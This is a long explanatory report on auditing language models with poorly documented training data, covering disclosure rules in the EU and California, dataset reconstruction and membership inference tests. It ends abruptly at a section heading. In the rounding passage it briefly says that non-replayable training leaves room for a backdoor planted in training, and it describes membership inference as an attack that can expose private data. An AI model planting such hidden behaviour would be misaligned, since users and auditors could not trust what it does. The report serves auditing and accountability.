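# Auditing and certifying AI models with poorly documented training histories

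## What a training record contains and how it comes to be missing

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting it one piece at a time. Its predictions depend on billions of numbers called weights, which the developer adjusts in small steps during training until the model predicts a large body of example text well. A model's training history is everything that shaped its weights: the data, the order of the training stages, the rewards, any earlier models the developer used, and the runs the developer repeated or discarded. People who have to vouch for a model would like to see a record of that history but often cannot.

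Suppose a company that sells software to medical practices wants an independent examiner to certify its new assistant, which drafts letters to patients. To build the assistant, the company downloaded an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not its training data is public) and trained it further on several thousand sample letters that its staff wrote for the purpose. The model's maker published a short report that gives the size of the training data and lists the stages of training, but the report identifies no dataset, and the maker released none.

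The company's position is ordinary. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the official documents of 41 language-model releases against 24 criteria for disclosure about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The 27 open-weight releases met about five criteria on average, and the best of them met ten. The documents gave the size of the training data in enough detail for 23 of the 27 releases, and explained how the developer acquired the data for five. No release's documents included a breakdown by subject area, the training code, or enough information for an outsider to rebuild the dataset. Islam and Zaman mostly left out models without a technical report from the developer, so open-weight models in general are probably less well documented.

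### The stages of training

Most developers build language models in a similar sequence of stages. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient guide to that sequence because its developers released their data, code, training logs and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) along with the finished models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe each stage in *Olmo 3*.

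Developers start by collecting and filtering text. The Olmo developers gathered web pages and academic papers and removed duplicates, leaving a cleaned pool of 9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). From this pool they drew a mix of about 6 trillion tokens for training. An auditor has to distinguish the pool from the mix, because a mix can leave out some documents and repeat others. A published list of sources describes at best the pool.

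In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in the mix, and after every batch the training program adjusts the weights to improve the predictions slightly. Olmo 3 went through up to 5.9 trillion tokens this way, then 100 billion tokens of more selective material on mathematics, code and general knowledge, which the developers call midtraining, and then another 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents. A summary like this one leaves out details, such as that for the larger model, with 32 billion weights, the developers ran midtraining twice in parallel and merged the results, and that they restarted pretraining after crashes.

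Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller or more specific set of data. The data is usually example requests with good answers. A variant called preference tuning uses pairs of answers, one better than the other. The company with the letter-writing assistant does only the fine-tuning itself, and the maker of its base model did all the earlier training.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training material. It writes answers, a scoring rule rewards some of them, and training makes the rewarded kind more likely. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy that went into Olmo 3, divides this work between a generator that produces the answers and a trainer that updates the weights on them. Unless the developer saves the answers, they disappear when the run ends, and nobody can download them from anywhere else. Ettinger and colleagues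 also ran each stage after pretraining several times with different settings, which normally produces some runs that don't contribute to any released model.

Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, and it can happen at any stage where the data is text. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* reports that the Olmo developers used about 4.9 million GPU hours to generate synthetic data for the later stages. When an earlier model writes the training examples, its history becomes part of the new model's. A developer could publish every fine-tuning example and still leave a large gap in the training record if an undocumented model wrote them.

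Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose that developers log events at every stage in a form that resists later tampering. Their list goes beyond technical data. It includes decisions, such as who approved a large training run and who waived a restriction on a data source. The records that the stages can leave look roughly like this:

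| Stage | Records it can leave |
|---|---|
| Collection and filtering | Sources, dates and licences; filtering and deduplication code; a manifest, meaning a file-by-file list of the final dataset |
| Pretraining | Code and settings; the random seed (the number that fixes the program's random choices); the order of the data; logs; checkpoints |
| Fine-tuning | Identity of the starting model; the exact dataset version; preference pairs and who judged them; approvals |
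| Reinforcement learning | Prompts; the definition of the reward, or the model that assigned it; the answers and their scores; checkpoints |
| Distillation | Name and version of the earlier model; the prompts it received; the outputs that the developer kept |

Checkpoints are especially useful to outsiders. *Represented but misread* (2026) examined how the later stages of training change a model, using six open-weight base models. The developers of OLMo and Apertus had released a checkpoint after each stage, so the paper could trace the changes stage by stage. For Gemma 3 and Qwen3, it compared the pretrained model with the final one, so it could not show what happened in between.

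### Four kinds of gap

Some records are missing because nobody made them. Grác and Ukrop, in *Unpacking AI's black box*, an article from the software company Red Hat, point out that the hardware, the versions of the software libraries and the amount of computation are often available only while training is running. A library version that nobody writes down at the time can't be found later. Ojewale and colleagues describe the same problem inside organisations that deploy models, where information sits in experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads, or nobody recorded it.

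The size of this gap is hard to measure. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them, and found that 7.1% list a training dataset in their metadata and 29.6% name a base model. An empty field is weak evidence that no record exists, since the uploader may have private notes or mention the data elsewhere on the page. Still, if a hobbyist uploaded the model two years ago and left the field empty, there is probably no proper record.

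Other records existed and were lost. OpenAI trained GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 partly on two book collections, Books1 and Books2, which authors who are suing the company allege came from a pirate library. OpenAI (2025) told the court in a letter that it had removed both collections in July 2022, a year before any plaintiff sued over its training on books. An earlier letter from its lawyers gave "non-use" as the reason and admitted that the company had not yet located copies, according to the litigation website ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), which quotes the letter. OpenAI later tried to retract that letter and claimed legal privilege over its reasons. By the time of its 2025 letter to the court, it had recovered the versions used for GPT-3, so the loss was partly reversible.

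Judge Wang noted in an order quoted by ArcaMax, a news site, that OpenAI says these are the only training datasets it has ever deleted. In January 2026 another judge told the company that its changing position was "not a good look" but conceded that the messages might be privileged, Bloomberg Government reported in *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026). The reason for the deletion matters to an auditor because routine housekeeping and the removal of awkward evidence leave the same files missing but justify very different amounts of trust in whatever the developer has kept.

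A developer may also have the record and withhold it. Meta's report on its first Llama model named the data sources and the proportion of each, but Islam and Zaman found no equivalent breakdown in the reports on later versions. Withholding seems to be growing more common among large developers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the most opaque topics. Part of that fall may come from new indicators and newly added companies, but Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, which the index covered in both years, each lost more than ten points. Legal duties to disclose training data, such as those in the EU's AI Act, are meant to counter this withholding.

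Makers also withhold training information to different degrees. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the market for open models, distinguishes models with no information on training data, models with a general description (such as "web data"), and models with a detailed list of datasets that remain proprietary. For a model derived from another, the study's annotators looked only at the data used for the derivation. Under that rule, the letter-writing assistant would count as fully disclosed if the company published its sample letters, although nobody outside the maker knows what the base model trained on. The rule makes sense for tracking trends in openness, but it would mislead a buyer who thought the label described the whole model.

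An outside auditor usually cannot tell a withheld record from one that never existed. Islam and Zaman score a criterion zero when the documents do not meet it, and they do not infer from a zero that the developer hid anything.

Even a complete and public record can be impossible to check. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox et al., 2026) attributes this to rounding. Computers round the result of nearly every calculation, so the order in which they add numbers affects the sum. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.004, which rounds back to 1.00, and adding a second 0.004 again leaves 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and 1.00 plus 0.008 rounds to 1.01. Graphics processors split long sums into thousands of parallel parts, and different chips combine the parts in different orders. Someone who follows a published recipe exactly will therefore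 get slightly different weights from those of the released model, and cannot show by comparing the weights that the recipe produced that model.

Donaghy and colleagues argue that this leaves room for undisclosed data or for a backdoor, which is behaviour planted in training that appears only when a particular input is present. They work for Gensyn, which offers its own fully replayable model as the remedy, so they have an interest in stressing the problem. The rounding effect is not in dispute, but how much it matters is debatable, since approximate checks exist and give probabilistic answers. Most buyers face a simpler version of the same problem. Grác and Ukrop observe that most users cannot verify that a model matches its inventory of components, even when the developer supplies a full one.

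### Evaluation, audit and certificate

People often use "evaluation", "verification" and "audit" interchangeably, but distinguishing them makes the company's request for certification easier to understand. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation as any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. Verification is the narrower task of confirming whether a specific claim is true. An audit is a systematic examination by a qualified party of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. It ends in a conclusion that others can rely on to a stated degree, called the assurance level.

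A certificate is the examiner's formal statement, issued at the end of an audit, that certain claims hold within a stated scope. For the letter-writing assistant, an evaluation might consist of having it draft 2,000 letters and counting those with a wrong date or another patient's details. An audit would include that test but also examine who chose the 2,000 cases, whether the company tested the version it sells, and what the staff put into the sample letters. The company shows the certificate to its customers, but the certificate can be no better than the audit behind it. A customer who sees only the certificate cannot tell a thorough audit from a hasty one unless the certificate describes the work.

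### Three kinds of claim

What the examiner can honestly certify depends on the kind of claim. The company might want a statement about behaviour under tested conditions, such as that the assistant never disclosed one patient's details to another in 2,000 trial letters. It might want a statement that the examiner can check from the weights alone, such as that the file installed at a practice is identical to the one the examiner tested, or that fine-tuning changed only certain layers of the downloaded model. Or it might want a statement about the training history, such as that no medical records went into the model at any stage.

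A missing record matters least for claims about the weights. The examiner has both the downloaded model and the finished assistant, and can compare them without knowing how the maker produced the downloaded model. But these claims are narrow. Questions about descent, such as which earlier model a model came from, are about history, though the weights sometimes provide evidence.

A missing training record weakens claims about behaviour somewhat more. Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues, in *Auditing AI*, compare what an auditor can learn from the training data, the training procedure, the untrained model and the finished model. They conclude that an auditor can establish how a system behaves only from the finished model, since the same data can produce both a discriminatory hiring tool and a fair one, depending on how the developer uses it. That is right for the conditions an auditor tests, but no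 auditor can test them all, and a training record would help in choosing which to test. It would also reveal contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data, which can inflate test scores. None of the 41 releases that Islam and Zaman examined met the criterion for reporting overlap between training and test data.

A missing training record most weakens claims about a model's training history. One patient file in the training data would disprove a claim that no medical records were used, but to prove the claim, the examiner would have to account for everything the model trained on. For a model like Olmo 3, that means trillions of tokens of text as well as any material that other models wrote. Testing the assistant is a poor substitute, because a model that trained on patient files may never reproduce one during the test. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight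 AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives a similar example, in which proof-of-training methods could let a developer prove that it excluded a certain type of harmful data.

How much the examiner can establish also depends on why the record is missing. If the maker is withholding a list of its training data, it could show the list to the examiner in confidence. If it never kept one, even its full cooperation would not help much. Even with the list, the examiner still needs a way to connect it to the weights the company downloaded.

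The company has no power over any of this. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a firm that builds on someone else's model would be fully credible only if that model had also been audited. They are writing about the most capable closed models and note that only part of their proposal carries over to open-weight ones, but the company's audit depends on the maker's model in the same way. The company can let the examiner read all its files on the sample letters, but its only information about the maker's data is the short report and the weights.

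## Disclosure rules for training data and how they treat gaps

The company with the letter-writing assistant cannot force the maker of its base model to open its files, but Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, as most language models can, and its provider is, roughly, whoever puts it on the EU market. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025 and covers open-weight models, even those with a free and open-source licence.

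Providers must use the standard form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The Commission wanted summaries to cover every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning without going into technical detail, so as to balance the interests of people who need the information, such as authors whose books a developer may have used, against developers' trade secrets.

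### The template, field by field

The first part of the form is for general information, including the provider's name, the model versions that the summary covers, and the date the model went on the EU market. For each kind of data (text, images, audio, video), the provider ticks one of three size bands and describes the content in general terms. The bands are very wide. For text, the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so Olmo 3, with its roughly 6 trillion, would fall in the same band as a model trained on a thousandth as much. The provider also lists the languages in the data and the date of the most recent data.

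The "model dependencies" field matters most for lineage, the chain of earlier models from which a model derives. A provider that built its model by modifying someone else's must name the earlier model and link to its summary, if there is one. The provider's own summary then covers only the data it used for the modification. *Economies of Open Intelligence* applied much the same rule, but here the reader can at least follow the link. The company with the letter-writing assistant probably has no summary to write, because fine-tuning on a few thousand letters is unlikely to make it the provider of a new general-purpose model.

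The second part lists the sources of the data:

| Source | What the provider must publish | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name of and link to each large dataset; a general description of the others | Names of the smaller datasets |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether there is any, and of what kind | The licensors and the content |
| Other private datasets | Names, if publicly known; otherwise a general description | Names that are not publicly known |
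| Web pages it crawled | Names and behaviour of its crawlers; collection dates; types of site; the top 10% of domain names | The remaining domains; individual pages |
| User data | Whether it trained on users' interactions, and from which services | Amounts |
| Synthetic data | Names of the models on the market that produced it; information about any others | Prompts and outputs |
| Anything else | A description in words | Names of individual sources |

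A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its kind that the provider used. A provider that trained on 5 trillion tokens of public text would have to name any dataset of more than 150 billion tokens and could describe the rest together. A collection of a million patient letters, at 500 tokens each, would be 0.01% of the total, so the provider would not have to name it. The Commission suggests that the general description could mention personal data but does not require it.

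The provider ranks domain names by how much it scraped from each. Small and medium-sized firms need to list only the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer. Someone whose website isn't on the list can ask the provider whether it scraped the site. The Commission recommends that providers answer, but they don't have to.

In the third part, the provider explains how it respected copyright owners' reservations of rights and, in general terms, how it kept illegal content out of the training data. EU copyright law generally allows developers to mine text and data unless the owner has reserved the rights. The Commission expressly excludes from this part any data selection meant to make the model more capable, although developers do much of their filtering for that purpose.

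The form has no fields for the proportions of the data mix, the order of training stages, reward definitions, or checkpoints. So even a perfect summary would not let an outsider rebuild the dataset or repeat the training.

### The clause for older models

Providers of models that went on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish a summary of the training data, and the Commission allows them to leave gaps. Such a provider should clearly state and justify any gap that remains despite its best efforts because the information is unavailable or retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden.

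The clause covers records that nobody made or that have since disappeared. It does not excuse a provider that has the information but would rather not share it, since the form already allows for trade secrets. This could help an auditor considerably, because the provider must state publicly what is missing and why, and could be fined for misreporting.

However, the Commission does not define "best efforts", and the form has no separate field for gaps, so providers are to report them in the optional comment boxes. Whether data is available can also depend on how hard a company is made to look for it. OpenAI recovered some of its deleted book data under pressure from a lawsuit, but most developers of older models will never face one.

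Newer models have no equivalent clause, only some flexibility on details such as collection dates. Together, the rules for older and derived models can leave most of a model's training data undisclosed for a time. Suppose a maker fine-tunes a model from 2024 and releases the result in 2026. The new model's summary covers the fine-tuning data and names the older model, whose own summary is not due until August 2027 and may have gaps. Until then, a buyer could find a complete and correct summary for the new model that covers almost none of the data it was trained on.

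### Who checks the summaries

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can request technical documentation, run evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Fines go up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

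The routine check is much narrower than these powers suggest. The European Commission says the AI Office may verify whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but will not go through individual works or check whether the provider used specific content. A false summary that looks complete could therefore pass. The office could look further if it had a reason to, but a published summary is not reliable evidence about the data just because the office has not challenged it.

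The first enforcement began within a month. The AI Office sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries nor joined its informal talks on compliance, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission did not name the recipients. The news site Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was still reviewing replies in October and that the requests do not in themselves establish an infringement.

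This gives the company with the letter-writing assistant a little leverage. Businesses that build a general-purpose model into their own products can complain to the AI Office about the model's provider, and Mondaq notes that a well-supported complaint can lead the office to open an inquiry. The Brussels Times reports in *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* that the Commission has also set up a whistleblower tool. Employees are probably the most likely to know that a summary is wrong.

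### What providers have published

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, graded the first summaries published. Mozilla funded the work, and two of the three researchers belong to the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin. They broke the form into 242 checks, such as whether the provider gives a contact address. Each check covers one of six qualities. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up a transparency score, and accessibility and comprehension make up a usefulness score. An evaluator marked each check sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient, weighted it by importance, and averaged the results into percentages and letter grades.

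A second evaluator then reviewed the marks with the first, and they recorded no disagreements. Having two people score separately would have better tested whether the marks are reproducible. A more serious limit for an auditor is that the researchers graded documents without access to the data behind them. A provider that answers "no" to the question about crawling has almost nothing further to fill in and loses no marks for the empty fields, even if the answer is false.

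In January 2026 the researchers found four summaries and a fifth document that resembled one. Apertus, from the Swiss AI Initiative, did best, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. The summaries for SmolLM3, Bielik and Bria 3.2 scored between 71% and 95%. The fifth document, for Microsoft's Phi-4, scored 33% for transparency (a D) and 25% for usefulness (an F). When asked whether it had trained on public data, Microsoft had answered that it follows the laws on personal information.

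That single failure deserves some caution because Microsoft had not labelled the document as an Article 53 summary, and Phi-4 came out before August 2025, so no summary was due until 2027. SmolLM3 derives from an earlier model that its summary does not describe. The researchers were unsure what the law required in that case, so they did not deduct marks.

In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that they had found no training data disclosures from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. They suggested that these companies were taking advantage of the year between the start of the duty to disclose and the start of its enforcement.

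OpenAI dated its training data summary for GPT-5.5 29 July 2026 and its summary for GPT-5.2 30 July, days before the AI Office gained its powers. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports 39 summaries found by 7 August and 20 thought to be missing. The average grade was about C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. By early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* site listed 80 summaries, 64 of them graded, and another 46 models that appeared to need one. MiniMax was the only Chinese provider listed in August, and ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent have since been added.

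The best grades still go to small developers that are open about their data, such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. Among the leading companies, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 has a C and a D+, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro has a C+ and a C. The lab that assigns the grades sets its own weights and wants more disclosure, but the problem is visible in the documents themselves.

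OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows how a completed disclosure form can leave gaps. Under large public datasets, OpenAI names only Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages released in dated versions. It doesn't say which version it used, so nobody can look up which pages were included. Where the form requires a list of the top domain names, OpenAI gives categories, such as "academic, research, patent, and other technical repositories". It describes its private datasets as covering a diverse set of domains and contexts. For the yes-or-no question about licensing agreements, OpenAI added a third box, "Other", and ticked it.

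The section on synthetic data is more informative. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra is not a modification of an earlier model, but that it generated training data with GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, among others, so an auditor knows that those models are part of Astra's history. However, OpenAI does not specify which version of GPT-5.6 it used, which makes that history harder to trace. The lab found a summary for the version called Luna but none for Sol.

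In August the AI Accountability Lab reported that no provider had listed the websites it crawled, and that some described their filters with wording such as "may use," which leaves open whether they filtered a given model's data at all. Missing records can't explain all of these omissions, because a company that runs its own crawler can usually find out which sites it visited.

### California's law

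California has a similar law, the Training Data Transparency Act (AB 2013), which took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, developers of generative AI systems must publish a "high-level summary" of their training data in twelve categories. These include how the developer acquired the data and cleaned or filtered it, whether the data contains copyrighted or private material, and whether any of it is synthetic.

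In some respects this is broader than the EU form, which covers filtering mainly for illegal content. The EU form is more specific about what counts as an answer, with a 3% threshold and a ranked domain list. The early results look alike. OpenAI's Californian disclosure lists public internet sources, licensed data, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data. Orr points out that copyright holders cannot tell from it whether their work is included.

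xAI sued to stop the law. The company argues that disclosure would reveal its trade secrets, in violation of the Fifth Amendment's protection of property, and would compel it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment. A federal court in California ruled against it in March 2026. Orr wrote in late October that the company was appealing. If the trade-secret argument succeeds, it will probably protect the details that would make a summary checkable, such as named datasets and websites. General descriptions seem less contentious, since xAI has published EU summaries for Grok 4.5 and a voice model.

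### Voluntary documentation

Developers also document data and models when no law requires it. A datasheet explains why a dataset's makers created it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and what it is suitable for. A model card usually gives a model's intended uses, test results and limitations, along with a short account of its training data. An AI bill of materials extends the software industry's inventories of program components to models and datasets. It is normally a machine-readable list of names, versions, suppliers and licences, and can include a fingerprint of each file, which is a short code computed from the file's contents.

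| Document | What a third party can check | What it usually cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | The contents, if the dataset is available | Why and how the makers collected it; whether a given model trained on it |
| Model card | The test results, by running the model again | The account of the training data |
| AI bill of materials | That a file matches its listed fingerprint; licences and versions of public components | That the list is complete; that the listed data produced the weights |

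For the letter-writing assistant, these documents work best on the part the company controls. Its staff could write a datasheet for the sample letters, and the examiner could read every letter and ask the staff whether they had worked from real patients' files. A bill of materials could include the fingerprint of the downloaded base model, which the examiner could recompute to confirm that the company started from that file. If the bill of materials also listed the datasets behind the base model, the examiner would have to take its maker's word for them, which is the difficulty that Grác and Ukrop describe.

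Many models also lack documentation. Blankvoort and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Liang and colleagues, which found that 44.2% of models on Hugging Face had a model card and that the cards varied widely in structure and content. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* found that far fewer models list a training dataset in their metadata. Nobody fines developers for leaving these documents incomplete, although customers can refuse to buy without them.

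### Why the data was chosen

Orr's main objection applies to any disclosure that lists a dataset's contents. He argues that such a list reveals little about why the developer chose them, and that those reasons determine whose data goes in, whose interests the developer protects and who bears the harm. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run their own web crawlers, and outsiders do not know how the crawlers find pages or which pages they collect first. Research on crawlers has found that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites run by institutions. Developers also make many of these decisions ad hoc, but documentation written afterwards presents them as an orderly process that left nothing open to dispute. Orr therefore doubts that enforcing the same kind of summary more strictly would do much to hold developers accountable.

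A domain list wouldn't explain a crawler's priorities, and the EU form by design leaves out most decisions about selection. But a developer's reasons are harder to verify than its sources. An auditor can sometimes find evidence in a model that a particular text was in its training data. No test on the weights would show why an engineer set a filter at a certain level two years ago. The reasons would have to be in records from the time, such as the decision logs that Ojewale and colleagues propose, and it is too late to start those for most models now in use.

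Blankvoort and colleagues concede that the EU template has significant shortcomings but call it the best current chance to see what leading models learned from. They argue that without it, rightsholders cannot verify whether companies respect their wishes, privacy watchdogs cannot assess whether a model trained on sensitive data, and researchers know little about what data developers train on. They add that small teams have produced good summaries, so the cost cannot be an obstacle for large companies.

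Even vague summaries are also useful to auditors because each is a dated public statement by a named company, which can be fined for getting it wrong. Later evidence may contradict the statement. If the maker of an open-weight model declares no dependencies, an examiner can compare the weights with those of likely ancestors. If it declares that it used no private datasets, a leaked contract could show otherwise. A flat "no" is therefore more useful to an auditor than a paragraph about diverse sources, which no evidence could contradict.

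The EU may eventually make vague disclosure riskier for developers. In a copyright consultation that ran until 3 November 2026, the Commission asked for views on record-keeping duties, independent audits, and a rebuttable presumption, tied to the existing transparency duties, that a developer used protected content. Slaughter and May's *EU Consults On Copyright Landscape In The Age Of Generative AI* (2026) stresses that these are options, not the Commission's preferences. Under such a presumption, a developer without records would have to prove that it did not use a work, which is very difficult from the weights alone.

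## Reconstructing training data after the fact

When a developer has published too little about its training data, others can sometimes recover part of the missing information. If the dataset still exists, they can examine it directly. Otherwise they must look for traces of it in the model, which usually gives weaker evidence.

### Datasets that survive without a description

University researchers gathered BookCorpus, a collection of self-published e-books, about a decade ago to train a system for matching films with novels. Google later used it to train BERT, an influential early language model, and OpenAI used it to train its first GPT model. The researchers had described the collection in one paragraph and six statistics.

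Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, wrote the missing datasheet for BookCorpus. The collectors no longer offered the dataset to the public, but a security flaw on their website let Bandy and Vincent download the files. These contained 984,846,357 words, exactly the published figure, so they were probably the original dataset or something very close to it.

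Examining the BookCorpus files turned up details that the collectors had not mentioned. The dataset was supposed to contain 11,038 books, but only 7,185 were unique, because many appeared under more than one genre. Another 98 files were empty, and 655 were probably truncated, since they were shorter than the collectors' minimum of 20,000 words. Romance made up 26% of the books, compared with 16% on Smashwords, the website they came from. One copyright notice, which asks readers who haven't bought the book to buy their own copy, appeared 788 times.

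Bandy and Vincent could not tell from the files who had collected the books, when they did it, or exactly how they cleaned the text. The individual book files also contained over 170 million fewer words than the combined files, a difference Bandy and Vincent could only partly explain. Most importantly for an auditor, they could not confirm that Google had trained BERT on this version of the dataset.

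LAION-5B was a public list of links to about 5.8 billion images with captions, according to Fortune (2023), and developers used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, Thiel reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that some of the links led to images of child sexual abuse. The Stanford Internet Observatory, his employer, put the number of known images in the hundreds in its summary, *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. LAION, the German nonprofit behind the list, had filtered it for such material before release. It withdrew the list at once and published a cleaned version eight months later, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

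Child-protection organisations supplied lists of known links and image fingerprints for the cleaned version. 404 Media reported that matching against these lists led to the removal of 2,236 links, including 1,008 that the Stanford team had found. This method can only find images that somebody has already identified. Many of the links had probably stopped working by then, as The Decoder noted, so nobody could check what they had pointed to when developers downloaded the images.

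The list also doesn't show which images a developer downloaded or later filtered out. The cleaning came too late for models already trained on the old version. The Stanford report recommended phasing those models out, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024).

Axios's *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) presented the case as an extreme example of developers not having or sharing clear records of their training material. That description fits the companies that built the image generators. But Thiel could search LAION-5B only because its makers had published it, and the same check would not have worked on a developer that kept its dataset secret.

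### Testing whether a text was in the training data

Most models have no publicly available training dataset, so an examiner has only the model to work with. The standard test is membership inference, which estimates whether a given text was in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) set out its basic form. Researchers usually call it an attack because it can expose private information.

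Suppose the examiner of the letter-writing assistant suspects that its base model was trained on a particular patient's discharge letter. The examiner first measures the model's loss on the letter, which is a score for how badly the model predicts it. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token in the letter, given the tokens before it. Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so a low loss hints that the letter was among them.

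It is only a hint, because some texts are easy to predict. A letter made up of standard phrases will have a low loss in any model that trained on similar letters. To allow for this, the examiner trains reference models in the same way as the model under test, some on data that includes the letter and some on data that doesn't, and measures the loss of each on the letter. The likelihood ratio attack, one of the strongest versions of the test, then computes

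Λ(x) = p_in(ℓ(x)) / p_out(ℓ(x))

Here x is the letter and ℓ(x) is the tested model's loss on it. The numerator is the probability of a loss of that size among reference models trained on the letter, and the denominator is the probability among those that were not. In practice, the examiner fits a normal curve to each group of losses and reads off the curve's height at ℓ(x).

For example, suppose the tested model has a loss of 2.1 on the letter. The reference models that trained on it average 2.0, the others average 2.3, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.2. The ratio is then about 1.5, so this loss is about 1.5 times more likely if the model trained on the letter than if it did not. An examiner who started at 50% should now put the probability that it did at about 59%.

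Finally, the examiner chooses a threshold and flags every text with a ratio above it. A lower threshold catches more of the texts the developer used, but also wrongly flags more of the others. If the examiner has only reference models that did not train on the letter, they can use a weaker version of the test that checks how unusual the loss would be among those models.

Strong tests of whether a model trained on a given text require many reference models, which are expensive to train. Most researchers had therefore either run strong tests on tiny models or used weaker tests without reference models, which often did little better than guessing. Some weaker tests had seemed successful because the researchers compared older texts, which the model might have trained on, with newer ones, which it could not have. A test can tell such texts apart by date or topic alone.

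Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran the strong version of the attack on a much larger scale. They trained over 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion weights each, on samples of web text. Each model trained on a random half of a pool of documents, so they knew exactly which documents were in its training data. They used 128 reference models for each test.

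The area under the curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen one that was not in the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Under typical training conditions, with one pass through an amount of data suited to the model's size, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million weights. The largest model, with about a billion weights, gave 0.553. Doubling the number of reference models from 128 to 256 made almost no difference.

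The test worked better when a model was trained on the same data more than once. For a model with 44 million weights, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass through the data and 0.744 after two passes through half as much data. For a model with 140 million weights, it reached 0.797 after ten passes. Texts used late in training were easier to detect than those used early, and longer texts were often easier to detect than short ones. For many texts, though, the result changed when Hayes and colleagues altered only the random order of the training data.

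These results probably overstate what an auditor could achieve with the same method, because the researchers knew the tested model's architecture and training settings and could draw on the same pool of data. The examiner of the letter-writing assistant would have none of this for the base model, and few auditors could afford to train even one reference model of its size. The largest model in the study is about thirty times smaller than the larger Olmo 3 model, so the results may not carry over to today's models. Bigger models were easier to test when the amount of training data was fixed.

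### How many flagged texts were really used

Even a good test of whether a text was in the training data can be wrong about most of the texts it flags, if the developer used few of the candidates. Suppose an examiner checks 10,000 medical letters, of which the developer used 1%, or 100. If the test catches 20% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it flags 20 letters that the developer used and 99 that the developer did not, so only about 17% of the flagged letters were in the training data. If the developer had used half of the candidates, that figure would be about 95%.

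The test in this example is much better than the one in Hayes and colleagues' experiments. They looked at the 1,000 texts that scored highest for their model with 140 million weights and found that 713 had been in its training data. Half of all the candidates had been in the training data, so the score raised the share only from 50% to 71%. If only 1% of the candidates had been in the training data, about 2.4% of the texts flagged at the same cutoff would have been in it.

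An auditor rarely knows in advance what share of the tested documents were in the training data. An auditor who tests every letter on a medical website probably faces a low share and should expect most positive results to be false. An auditor with a leaked email naming a particular archive can assume a much higher share. The test is more useful in the second case, where it adds to existing evidence.

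### Why membership inference cannot prove use

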